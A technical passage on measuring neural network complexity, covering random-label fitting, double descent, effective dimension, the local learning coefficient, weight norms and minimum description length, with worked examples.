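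The penalty also seems to work best when the candidates are all the same kind of model. In a small simulation with 75 training examples, Rahmouni found that AIC ranked four regression models in the same order as their errors on new data. But a decision tree, treated as having one parameter per leaf, had the best AIC of all, although its error on new data was higher than the best regression's. AIC was undefined for a tree that fitted the training data perfectly.

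The networks McInerney and Burke selected had roughly 16 to 60 examples per parameter, and Moody and Utans's had about five. The hypothetical small network has fewer than one.

### One parameter with infinite capacity

A parameter count can also understate how flexible a family of models is. The extreme case is the family of classifiers that assign a point x to one class if sin(αx) is positive and to the other if it is negative. This family has infinite capacity, although α is its only parameter.

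This works, for example, with points at 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. The value of α starts at π and increases by π times the reciprocal of each point that should be negative. Making only 0.01 negative adds 100π, so α = 101π. The three values are then sin(10.1π), sin(1.01π) and sin(0.101π), which are positive, negative and positive. Making 0.1 and 0.001 negative instead gives α = 1,011π. The same method works for any number of these points and any labels.

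The digits of α/π list the labels. AIC adds one nat for this parameter whether it stores three labels or three million, because the penalty depends on the number of parameters, not on how precisely each must be set.

### Fitting random labels

Like a sine curve, ordinary image networks can fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard architectures on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random labels, using the same training settings. The results below are for training without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or altered copies of the images.

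| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Three fully connected layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| One fully connected layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Every network memorized nearly all the random labels, and training took longer by only a small constant factor. Accuracy on the test images was about 10%, the same as guessing. On ImageNet, an Inception network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels in 1,000 classes without any change to the training settings.

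The small Inception network's generalization gap was 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. Its parameter count was the same both times, so no formula that depends only on the number of parameters and examples can predict both gaps. The table also gives reason to doubt the count as a way to rank architectures, because the network with the most parameters is 33 points less accurate than Inception.

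Structural risk minimisation has the same problem. Its penalty must hold for every source of data, including one with random labels, where this network makes no training errors but gets 90% of new images wrong. The penalty for the network's class must therefore be at least 0.9. Guessing has a training error of 0.9 and almost no penalty, so the network can at best match it, even with a perfect fit to the true labels.

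Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label runs count against one possible defence of the classical theory, that training reaches only a small, simple part of the family. In those runs, the same training procedure reached classifiers that had memorized noise. Memorization also doesn't require a huge network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one intermediate layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 103,000 parameters, fewer than the invented middle network has.

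### Double descent

The penalties reflect a U-shaped curve. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data falls as it stops underfitting, then rises once it starts to overfit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error fell again past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit the training data perfectly. They called the full curve double descent.

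Their clearest case is a network whose first layer has random weights that never change, so that training sets only the output weights. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST digits. The test error peaked at 10,000 features (outputs of the first layer), where the network was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell below the lowest point of the U-shaped curve before the peak, and it was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

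At the threshold, essentially one setting of the weights fits the data, however extreme those weights are. With more features, many settings fit, and the procedure selects the one with the smallest weights. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this by fitting networks to ten points on a graph. To pass through all the points, a network with 40 features needed weights with an overall size of about 695, while one with 4,000 features needed only about 159 and drew a smoother curve. They describe choosing the smoothest curve that fits as a form of Occam's razor. On this account, the larger family contained the simpler classifier, and a penalty on the number of parameters would have excluded it.

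Double descent also appeared when training adjusted every weight. With 4,000 digits and one intermediate layer, the peak came near 40,000 parameters (the number of examples times the number of classes), or a layer of about 50 units. Below this threshold, each network started from the trained weights of a smaller one, while larger networks started from random weights. When all the networks started from random weights, the curve was noisier but the peak was still visible.

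The rule of examples times classes is rough. It implies that fitting ImageNet perfectly takes about a billion parameters, yet the Inception network that memorized 95% of random labels for ImageNet has fewer than 30 million. The difference is partly because Belkin and colleagues required every output to match its target exactly, which is harder than getting the class right. For the invented example, the rule would put the threshold at 500,000 parameters, between the middle and large networks.

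In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues published work that found the same double descent curve in modern deep networks. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes one of their experiments, which trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes over the data, with 15% of the training labels made wrong. Nakkiran's group replaced the parameter count with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit almost perfectly. Test error peaks where this roughly equals the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a single network's test error can fall, rise and fall again during training. Adding training data can also increase test error, because it moves the peak towards larger networks and can bring it to a network that was previously past it. *More Data Can Hurt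 for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this effect in a simpler setting.

The peak depends heavily on conditions that someone choosing carefully would avoid. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) describes how wrong labels enlarge it. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also found a stronger peak with label noise, but concluded that a peak is not universal in deep learning. In *Dropout Drops Double Descent* (2023), switching off random units during training removed the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that stopping training early has a similar effect, and that studies of how language and vision models improve with size generally show no peak.

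The newest experiments suggest that the peak depends less on the size of the family than on using a single setting of its weights. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks of many widths on CIFAR-10. With 20% of the labels randomized, single networks showed the usual peak. When they averaged the predictions of many networks sampled by an approximate Bayesian method, there was no pronounced peak.

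When all the labels are random, nothing can do better than guessing, which has a loss of 2.303 nats. At one width near the threshold, single networks had an average loss of 8.659 nats because they were confidently wrong, while the averaged predictions had a loss of 2.303. Cheng and Spiegel conclude that the difference between one fitted network and a Bayesian average is a major contributor to the peak. Part of the classical intuition still holds in their mathematics, because one term in their bound on the loss, the unavoidable loss from not knowing the right parameters, can only grow as the family grows.

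A penalty that always rises with the parameter count cannot match a test error that falls, rises and then falls again as parameters are added. The mismatch might disappear with a better measure of complexity, as Alicia Curth and colleagues have argued for several methods other than deep learning, but the parameter count would still be the wrong measure.

### When more parameters predict higher accuracy

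Evidence from architecture search, the automated search for good layouts, counts directly against the penalty. To compare search methods with less compute, researchers trained every architecture in a fixed set and published the results. One such collection, NAS-Bench-201, released in 2020, covers 15,625 small image networks. Accuracy in these collections tends to rise with the number of parameters, and ranking networks from most parameters to fewest became a standard baseline for methods that try to predict accuracy without training.

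This correlation is due in large part to the operations available in NAS-Bench-201. Each connection in a network is one of five operations, and only the two convolutions have weights. The other three average neighbouring values, pass the input along unchanged or remove the connection. A higher parameter count therefore mostly means more convolutions, which image networks need. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison of different designs, parameter count was a poor guide to performance.

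Recent work has moved away from counting the raw number of parameters for or against a network. Rahmouni's 2026 review recommends other diagnostics for neural networks, including cross-validation and compression. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a larger model can be simpler because, past the interpolation threshold, it can fit about as well as a smaller one and still be more compressible. If that were true of the invented large network, its 11 million parameters could have a shorter description than the middle network's 270,000.

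## Measuring effective complexity

Measures of effective complexity depend on the trained network, not only on its architecture. In the invented example, the large network, with 11 million parameters, might be no more complex by such a measure than the middle one, with 270,000. But these measures define complexity in different ways, and many can change greatly while the network's outputs stay the same.

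### Parameters that the data determine

One approach is to count only the parameters whose values the data determine. Suppose training has ended at a low point of the loss. In some directions away from that point the loss rises steeply, so the data leave little freedom there. In other directions it hardly rises, and a wide range of values would do equally well. The number of well-determined parameters, γ, is

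γ = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

where λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in direction i, and α is the strength of the prior preference for small weights. The curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. (Watanabe's λ, which has no subscript, is a different quantity.)

Each term in the effective number of parameters is the fraction of the prior variance that the data removed in one direction. The variance in direction i is 1/α before training and about 1/(λᵢ + α) afterwards, so that fraction is λᵢ/(λᵢ + α). With α = 1 and curvatures λᵢ of 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01, and the effective number of parameters is 2.5 out of five.

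γ depends on α as well as on the network. The same five curvatures give a γ of 3.5 if α is 0.1 and 1.5 if α is 10, so a fair comparison of two networks needs the same α for both.

### Effective dimension in deep networks

MacKay applied this sum to neural networks in 1992, and Moody argued around the same time for using it to select architectures. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived it for modern networks under the name effective dimensionality. The main obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which would have 1.2 × 10^14 entries for the invented large network. The Lanczos method finds the largest eigenvalues without writing the matrix down, by repeatedly multiplying it by a vector. Maddox and colleagues used 100 eigenvalues for ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network. Each eigenvalue adds at most one to the sum, so this estimate cannot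 exceed 100. It can rank networks, but it is not a literal count of the parameters in use.

Maddox and colleagues illustrated undetermined directions with a network of 2,181 parameters, trained to classify 1,000 points arranged in a spiral. They moved the weights by half the length of the weight vector along the 500 flattest directions without changing the network's label for any point. A move about 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially changed the boundary between the classes.

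They also trained ResNet18s of many widths on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Among the networks with a training loss near zero, the wider ones had a lower effective dimension and a lower test loss, despite having more parameters. In a second experiment, with convolutional networks of varying width and depth, the wide, shallow networks had a high effective dimension and overfitted, while deeper ones had a lower effective dimension and overfitted less.

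These comparisons were between networks of one design with similarly low training loss, and both conditions matter. A lower γ could reflect confidence rather than simplicity, because the curvature of the log loss falls as a network becomes more confident. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. The invented small network's average training loss of 0.10 nats corresponds to a p of about 0.905, and the large network's 0.001 nats to about 0.999. On the two-class formula, this difference alone makes the large network's curvature 86 times lower.

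As McInerney and Burke's search for the right layout showed, a low effective count also doesn't rule out surplus units.

Takeuchi's information criterion replaces the k in AIC with a number based on the curvature and on how much the loss gradient varies between examples. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) reports a high correlation between the criterion and the generalization gap where parameters far outnumber examples. For four models on the Tiny MNIST dataset, however, the rank correlations were mostly in the wrong direction, ranging from −0.63 to 0.28.

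### The local learning coefficient

Curvature doesn't fully capture flatness. For example, w⁴ has zero curvature at its minimum but still rises on both sides. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure that accounts for this, a local version of Watanabe's λ. In Watanabe's formula, training loss plus λ ln n, λ replaces half the parameter count.

The local learning coefficient, λ, is defined using the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For example, λ is 1 for the loss w₁² + w₂², an ordinary bowl, and ¼ for w₁²w₂⁴, which is flat along both axes. Making ε 16 times smaller shrinks the volume 16-fold in the bowl but only twofold in the flatter case. Informally, λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time ε halves.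 If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ is d/2, which gives the BIC penalty again.

In practice, one estimates λ by disturbing the trained network:

1. Start at the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a pull back towards the starting point and random noise.
2. Average the training loss over the settings visited, and subtract the loss at the starting point.
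3. Multiply the difference by n / ln n, where n is the number of training examples.

The invented example has 50,000 images, so the multiplier is about 4,621, and an average rise of 0.01 nats per image gives an estimate of about 46. Each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, because their true coefficients are known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million parameters. When they then trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) each gave a lower λ and a higher test accuracy, even though the training loss was close to zero in most runs.

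No one knows the true λ for ResNet18, so those estimates are useful only for comparison. Lau and colleagues compare models that share a context, for example by varying one training setting and holding the rest constant. Comparing the three invented architectures would go beyond that, but it is still possible to calculate how large a difference in λ would matter. For two solutions with comparable training loss, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives the difference in score as the difference in λ times ln n. The invented large network's total training loss is 950 nats below the middle network's, and ln 50,000 is 10.82. The large network would therefore still score better than the middle network unless its λ was more than 88 higher, which is tiny compared with the difference of 10.7 million parameters.

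Recent theory supports reading the local learning coefficient λ as a measure of complexity. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that 2λ is at least the number of directions with nonzero curvature, which is at least γ. The paper also bounds the number of distinct loss functions needed to approximate every network in a small neighbourhood. This bound depends on λ but not explicitly on the number of parameters. It assumes that some setting of the weights predicts as well as any function could.

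The theory does not yet provide a procedure for choosing architectures. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but not for stochastic gradient descent. Exact formulas for λ are known only in special cases, so *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for one class of small networks. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) measures how λ grows with problem difficulty in several families of small models. Some results matched the theory and others did not.

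*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes measuring the volume instead of the exponent λ, partly to compare networks in unrelated regions of weight space, which is closer to what someone choosing between architectures needs. No study yet appears to have directly tested λ by estimating it for classifiers of several architectures and checking the ranking against held-out error.

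### Weight norms and flatness

Other measures use the size of the weights. One is the squared norm, which is the sum of the squared weights. Of Belkin and colleagues' curves through ten points, the one with smaller weights was also smoother, which suggests why the norm might matter. The path norm also accounts for how weights combine across layers. It is computed by squaring every weight, feeding the network an input of all ones, adding up the outputs and taking the square root.

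Flatness measures are based on how much noise a network's weights can tolerate. One version adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight and finds the largest σ that raises the training error by no more than 0.1 on average. A network that tolerates little noise has a high 1/σ² and counts as sharp. This version puts large networks at a disadvantage, because noise of size σ on k weights moves them a total distance of about σ√k. The same σ would move the invented large network's weights 13.5 times as far as the small network's.

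Maddox and colleagues compared these measures with effective dimension on their CIFAR-100 networks. A useful measure of complexity should correlate strongly and positively with the generalization gap.

| Measure | Correlation with gap, varying width | Correlation with gap, varying width and depth |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Sharpness, 1/σ² | −0.86 | −0.89 |
| Sharpness, noise scaled to each weight | 0.68 | 0.83 |
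| Path norm | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Logarithm of path norm | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The correlation for plain sharpness has the wrong sign, as expected from the effect of network size. Effective dimension does well, but the logarithm of the path norm also does well and scores higher in the second column. Maddox and colleagues tried the logarithm while looking for a way to make the path norm work, so its score may be partly due to selection. The logarithm ranks the networks in the same order as the path norm itself, so the increase from 0.53 to 0.93 also shows how much these correlations depend on the scale.

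### Sensitivity to the input

Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, measured how networks respond to small changes in the images instead of the weights. For each test image, they computed the derivative of every class probability with respect to every input value. For CIFAR-10, these derivatives form a 10 by 3,072 matrix called the Jacobian. The Jacobian norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the network's sensitivity is the average norm over test images. The calculation needs no labels. The size of the matrix depends only on the task, so it is the same for every architecture.

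"Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks" (Novak et al., 2018) reports on 2,160 fully connected networks that fitted every CIFAR-10 training label. The network that generalized best had the most parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the smallest one able to fit the data. The norm of the input-output Jacobian, which measures how sensitive a network's output is to small changes in its input, correlated with the generalization gap on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. In paired comparisons, sensitivity was also higher under conditions associated with worse generalization, namely training on random rather than true labels and training on the whole dataset at once rather than in small batches.

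Novak and colleagues also counted how often units switched between their linear pieces as an image shifted sideways. That count did not work for comparing networks of different sizes, because a larger network has more units that can switch.

The Jacobian norm can mislead too. A classifier that ignores the image has a norm of zero, so the norm is meaningless without a check on fit. High confidence can also lower the norm. Suppose a two-class network outputs a logit of 2, which is a probability of 0.88, and the logit changes at a rate of 1 with respect to some pixel. The probability then changes at a rate of 0.105. Multiplying the last layer by 5 leaves every label unchanged but cuts this rate to 0.0002. Novak and colleagues found some misclassified test images where the norm was many orders of magnitude lower than on correctly classified ones.

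They connect their measure to Occam's razor by treating it as a prior belief. The claim that small changes to a photograph's pixels preserve its true label is easier to defend than the claim that the true classifier has few parameters. This argument is specific to the task, and they caution against extending it to problems such as weather forecasting. They also leave convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, to future work.

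### What rescaling does to the measures

A complexity measure should not change when the same function is written with different weights. One test uses a network with one ReLU unit, an incoming weight a, an outgoing weight b and no biases. When a and the input x are positive, the output is abx, so weights (a, b) of (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function. If the only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1, and the loss is half the squared error, both settings have zero loss.

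| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 2 | 100.01 |
| Largest curvature | 2 | 100.01 |
| γ, with α = 1 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Directions with nonzero curvature | 1 | 1 |
| Local learning coefficient | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Path norm | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitivity of the output to the input | 1 | 1 |

With weights of (1,000, 0.001), the squared norm and the curvature would both exceed a million. Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that this kind of change can make a minimum look arbitrarily sharp. The effect on γ is limited because γ cannot exceed the number of curved directions, but it still rises by almost half. For this reason, Maddox and colleagues compare only networks whose weights enter the function in the same way. The invented networks may not meet that condition if their designs differ.

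The local learning coefficient passes this test by design, since smooth, reversible changes of variables do not affect it. The path norm also passes, because the factors of 10 and 0.1 cancel along each path. However, multiplying only the last layer by 10 changes the path norm, even though every predicted label stays the same.

### Recounting double descent

A better measure of complexity might also restore the classical U-shaped curve. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue this in *A U-turn on Double Descent* for decision trees, boosting (adding trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and linear regression. They re-examined experiments in which Belkin and colleagues found double descent, and noticed that the method of adding parameters changed partway through.

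The tree experiment first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then averaged more and more full-grown trees. Test error follows an ordinary U-shaped or falling curve as leaves are added to a fixed number of trees, and it falls and levels off as more trees of a fixed size are added. Joining the two curves creates the second descent, and switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees moves or removes the peak.

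In linear regression, the switch is less obvious. It happens when features outnumber examples and the procedure starts choosing the perfect fit with the smallest weights. Curth and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to combining all the features into n new ones without using the labels, where n is the number of examples, and then fitting those n by ordinary least squares. Extra features improve the combinations but do not increase the number of fitted dimensions.

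To put all three methods on one scale, they use the fact that each prediction is a weighted sum of training labels. The effective number of parameters is

p = n × (average over inputs of the sum of the squared weights)

where the weights are those on the training labels. If a method averages the labels of the 5 nearest of 10,000 training examples, each has a weight of 1/5, the squares add up to 1/5, and p is 2,000. Using only the nearest example gives 10,000. Averaging many trees spreads each prediction over more labels and lowers p in the same way.

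The value of p depends heavily on which inputs are used to compute it. On the training examples, an interpolating linear regression returns each label, so p stays at n however many features there are. On new inputs, p falls as features are added beyond the point where the model first interpolates. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against p for new inputs, the double descent curve became U-shaped in all three cases.

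This does not settle the matter for deep networks, which Curth and colleagues deliberately left out. A deep network does not come with a set of weights on the training labels, so the formula cannot be applied directly. They also have not shown that widening a deep network involves a hidden switch like the one from leaves to trees. They suggest looking for one, perhaps through the links between gradient descent and smallest-weight solutions.

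They also dispute the Hessian-based explanation. They argue that in linear regression, γ does not fall once there are more features than examples, so it cannot account for the second descent. This is correct if α and the scale of the features stay fixed, because adding a feature can never lower any of the nonzero curvatures. But Maddox and colleagues reported an effective dimension that mirrored double descent in a linear model, which suggests that their result depends on some further choice in the calculation. Their deep network results are separate evidence, but this disagreement makes the explanation less secure.

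### An audit of stability

Yiding Jiang and colleagues (2019) and Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) ran large comparisons of generalization measures. They often checked only whether a measure rose or fell with the error when a training setting changed. According to Zhang and Louis in *Position* (2025), these comparisons showed that no single measure explains generalization under every change.

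Zhang and Louis tested whether a complexity measure stays stable when the network's performance does. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They used training sets of 100 to 50,000 images and changed only the optimizer or the learning rate.

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm | Trend as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|---|
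| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts at 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error barely changed between the three settings. The path norm also kept changing after a network had fitted every training label. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose under Adam and slowly fell under gradient descent with momentum. Zhang and Louis suggest that training keeps enlarging the outputs after the network has fitted all the labels, because this further lowers the log loss, and that Adam amplifies the effect.

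The most damaging result for using the path norm in practice comes from fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits. One network, trained with Adam, had a test error of 3.1% and a path norm of 0.379. Another was trained by gradient descent after the pixels of the training and test images were shuffled independently, which destroyed the pattern. Its test error was 49.8%, close to guessing, but its path norm was only 0.105, so choosing the network with the lower path norm would have meant choosing the useless one.

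They also scored stability across two datasets and three architectures, with 28 combinations of settings and eight seeds for each. For each measure, they compared pairs of runs that used the same architecture and data and had test errors within one percentage point of each other. The table gives the typical ratio between the measure's two values in a pair.

| Measure | Typical ratio between equally accurate runs |
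|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1.0 |
| Inverse margin (closeness of training examples to the class boundary) | 1.2 |
| Sharpness | 1.5 |
| Weight norm | 2.4 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms (how much each can stretch its input) | about 10^28 |

Parameter counts get a perfect stability score because every run in a group has the same architecture. But the count is also the same whether the labels are true or random. As Zhang and Louis say, a measure can be stable without being correct. A bound that combines the weight norm with σ has the same problem. It was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm, but gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' errors on the three datasets were clearly different.

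### Objections to the audit

One objection is that a measure should respond to the optimizer, because the optimizer affects which classifier training reaches. Zhang and Louis agree, provided the classifier changes in a way that matters. Two runs with equal test error may have found different classifiers, so the ratios in the table cannot fully answer this objection, but a separate experiment does. They prove that, in a network whose normalization layers cancel any overall scaling of the weights, a suitable schedule of rising learning rates produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with ever larger weights. When they made the learning rate rise faster, the path norm grew by many orders of magnitude while the test error hardly changed.

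Another objection is that better versions of these measures already correct for scale. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested such versions and still found reversals. But their scores partly support the objection, since a version of the combined bound that scales the noise to each weight had a typical ratio of only 1.09, compared with 1.7 for the original.

Zhang and Louis favor an alternative bound, based on the Bayesian evidence for an infinitely wide version of the network, but it is also open to question. Although it ranked the datasets correctly, it is stable partly because it ignores the optimizer. Zhang and Louis accept this and describe the bound as a tool for calibration.

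The audit holds the architecture fixed, so it does not test whether a measure ranks architectures correctly. Its stability scores also leave out effective dimension, the local learning coefficient and sensitivity to the input. It does suggest a check to make before using any measure to break the tie between the invented middle and large networks. The check is to train each architecture with several seeds, optimizers and learning rates, and see how much the measure varies among runs with about the same validation error. If the path norm typically differs by a factor of 2.9 between equally accurate runs of one architecture, a twofold difference between the two architectures is no reason to prefer either.

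## Counting the bits needed to describe the weights

Measures of effective complexity don't determine how much extra complexity a better fit justifies. The minimum description length principle settles this by measuring both complexity and fit in bits. The rule is to choose the model that gives the shortest description of the data, including the description of the model itself. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen did the most to develop the principle, starting in 1978.

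The principle relies on the fact that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. *Model Selection Based on Minimum Description Length* (Grunwald, 2000) illustrates this with sequences of 10,000 bits. A very short program can print a sequence that repeats 0001 over and over. For tosses of a fair coin, the probability that a code saves k bits is less than 2^−k, so a code has almost no chance of saving even 20. A sequence with four times as many ones as zeros, but no other pattern, can be encoded in about 7,200 bits.

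Every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. When p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, this is the network's log loss in base 2, so the total training loss is the number of bits needed to send the training labels to someone who already has the network.

### The two-part code

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, imagine a sender who has the training inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The two have agreed on an architecture. For a classifier, a two-part code then works like this:

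1. The sender trains the network and sends its weights (counting biases as weights).
2. The sender sends the labels, in a code built from the network's probabilities.
3. The receiver runs the network on each image, gets the same probabilities and uses them to decode the labels.

The description length is the total number of bits needed to describe the weights and the labels. Telling the receiver which of three architectures to use adds only 1.6 bits.

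| Invented example | Bits for the labels | Bits for the weights, at 32 bits each | Bits per weight at which the total equals guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 7,213 | 1,920,000 | 2.65 |
| Middle network | 1,443 | 8,640,000 | 0.61 |
| Large network | 72 | 352,000,000 | 0.015 |
| Guessing | 166,096 | none | |

Computers often store each weight in 32 bits. At that precision, guessing gives the shortest description by a wide margin, and the invented small network comes second. The last column shows how much less precise the weights must be for each network to beat guessing.

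An average of less than one bit per weight is possible if most weights are zero. Suppose all but 10,600 of the invented large network's 11 million weights could be set to zero without raising its training loss. Listing the positions of the remaining weights and giving each a 4-bit value would take about 164,000 bits, just within the limit. But the large network needs only 1,371 fewer bits than the middle network to describe the labels, so its total description is shorter only if its weights take at most 1,371 bits more.

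### A network for diagnosing breast cancer

A limit on description length can rule out networks before anyone trains them. Smyth (1990), in *On Stochastic Complexity and Admissible Models for Neural Network Classifiers*, calls a model inadmissible if its description is longer than a known complete description of the data. The starting limit is the length of the labels encoded without a model, since that encoding is always available.

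Smyth applied this to 439 samples of breast tissue. Physicians had rated each sample on nine characteristics, such as the uniformity of cell size, and later tests had shown whether it was benign or malignant. The two classes were almost equally common, so the labels took about 439 bits. In his networks, each hidden unit checked for a combination of yes-or-no features. A unit's link to the output cost ½ log₂ 439, or 4.39 bits, and specifying what the unit checked cost log₂ K + 1 bits, where K is the number of features. Taking K as nine, the largest admissible number of hidden units is

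439 / (4.39 + 3.17 + 1) = 51.3

or 51 in whole units.

The search then added units one at a time, and each shorter description lowered the limit. With five units in the network, Smyth could rule out any network with more than 21. The description length reached a minimum at 12 units, so the best network could have at most 16. By the same formula, a limit of 16 implies a total description of about 140 bits, a third of the original 439.

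The network with 12 units classified 94 of 96 separate test cases correctly, which is a good result for such a small network. But Smyth reports no test results for other sizes, so this is not evidence that a network with 12 units predicts better than one with 8 or 20.

Smyth also considered the BIC penalty, (k/2) log N. He used it for the links in his own network, where each weight was an estimated log probability, but thought it too large for ordinary networks. He noted that successful networks had far more parameters than this penalty would allow.

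His explanation was that the data justify stating a parameter only as precisely as they determine it. If a weight lies between −1 and 1 and must be specified in steps of 0.01, it has 200 possible values, which take 7.6 bits. With steps of 0.5 it has four possible values, which take 2 bits, and if any value will do, it takes no bits. The BIC penalty, which assumes a precision of about 1/√N for every weight, comes to 7.8 bits per weight in the invented example. That is almost three times as many bits per weight as even the small network can use and still beat guessing.

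### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Hinton and van Camp found a way to adjust the precision of each weight during training. They started from weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which amounts to a crude code. If the sender and receiver code the weights using a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, the number of bits needed to describe a weight rises with its square. But this code uses the same fine precision for every weight, which they call "a terrible waste of bits".

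The method trains a mean and a spread for each weight, so that the weight is a distribution instead of a single number. A weight with a wide spread takes fewer bits to describe, but the spread adds noise that worsens the network's predictions, so the correct outputs take more bits to send. Training minimizes the total number of bits.

It may seem odd that a noisy weight is cheaper, since the sender still has to send some precise value. The explanation is the bits-back argument:

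1. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution P for the weight.
2. After training, the sender has a narrower distribution Q, and uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value from it.
3. The sender sends this value in a code based on P, and then sends the labels.
4. The receiver decodes the labels, runs the same training procedure and arrives at the same Q.
5. From Q and the value, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

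The random bits could have been part of some other useful message, so the sender subtracts them from the cost. On average, the net cost of a weight is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and P, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If P is bell-shaped with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is bell-shaped with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is

ln(1/σ) + (σ² + μ² − 1)/2 nats.

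Describing a weight with μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.01 takes 6.1 bits. Widening σ to 0.5 reduces this to 0.64 bits, close to the invented middle network's limit of 0.61. A weight that the data do not determine at all can keep the prior distribution and then needs no bits.

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting how effective peptides (short chains of amino acids) are. They had 128 measurements of each molecule but only 105 training cases, and their network had 521 weights. They scored it on 420 other molecules, on a scale where predicting the average every time gives an error of about 1. With no penalty on the weights, the error was 0.967. Weight decay, tuned on part of the training set, reduced it to 0.317, and their method reduced it to 0.286. The advantage over weight decay is small and comes from a single task, and they describe the result as preliminary.

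In the same experiment, however, the shortest description came from a useless network whose weights were all equal except for the output bias, and whose error was about 1. Hinton and van Camp got good results only by counting 5% of the weights' description length at first and gradually raising this to 100%, which kept training away from the useless solution. They admitted that the useless network's shorter description was "a serious embarrassment" either for the principle or for their way of coding the weights. The code is a plausible cause, because Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier later found that codes of this kind compress image labels much less well than codes that never send the weights.

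### Convolution as a short description

Reusing the same weights in many places also shortens the description, as a convolutional layer does when it slides a filter across an image. On CIFAR-10 images, which have three colour channels, a 3 by 3 filter has 27 weights and produces 1,024 outputs, one for each pixel. A fully connected layer would need 3,145,728 weights for the same number of outputs. It could compute the same function, with most of its weights at zero and the other values repeated. At 16 bits per weight, listing them all would take about 50 million bits, while the filter takes 432 bits plus a short rule for copying it.

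The copying rule must also be short. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) gives a formula that counts the bits for the distinct weight values and the bits for specifying which connection uses which value. If the sharing follows no pattern, the sender may have to list it connection by connection. For the filter above, the formula allows up to about 728,000 bits for this list, compared with 432 bits for the values. Pushing weights towards common values during training therefore does little to shorten the description unless the sharing follows a simple pattern.

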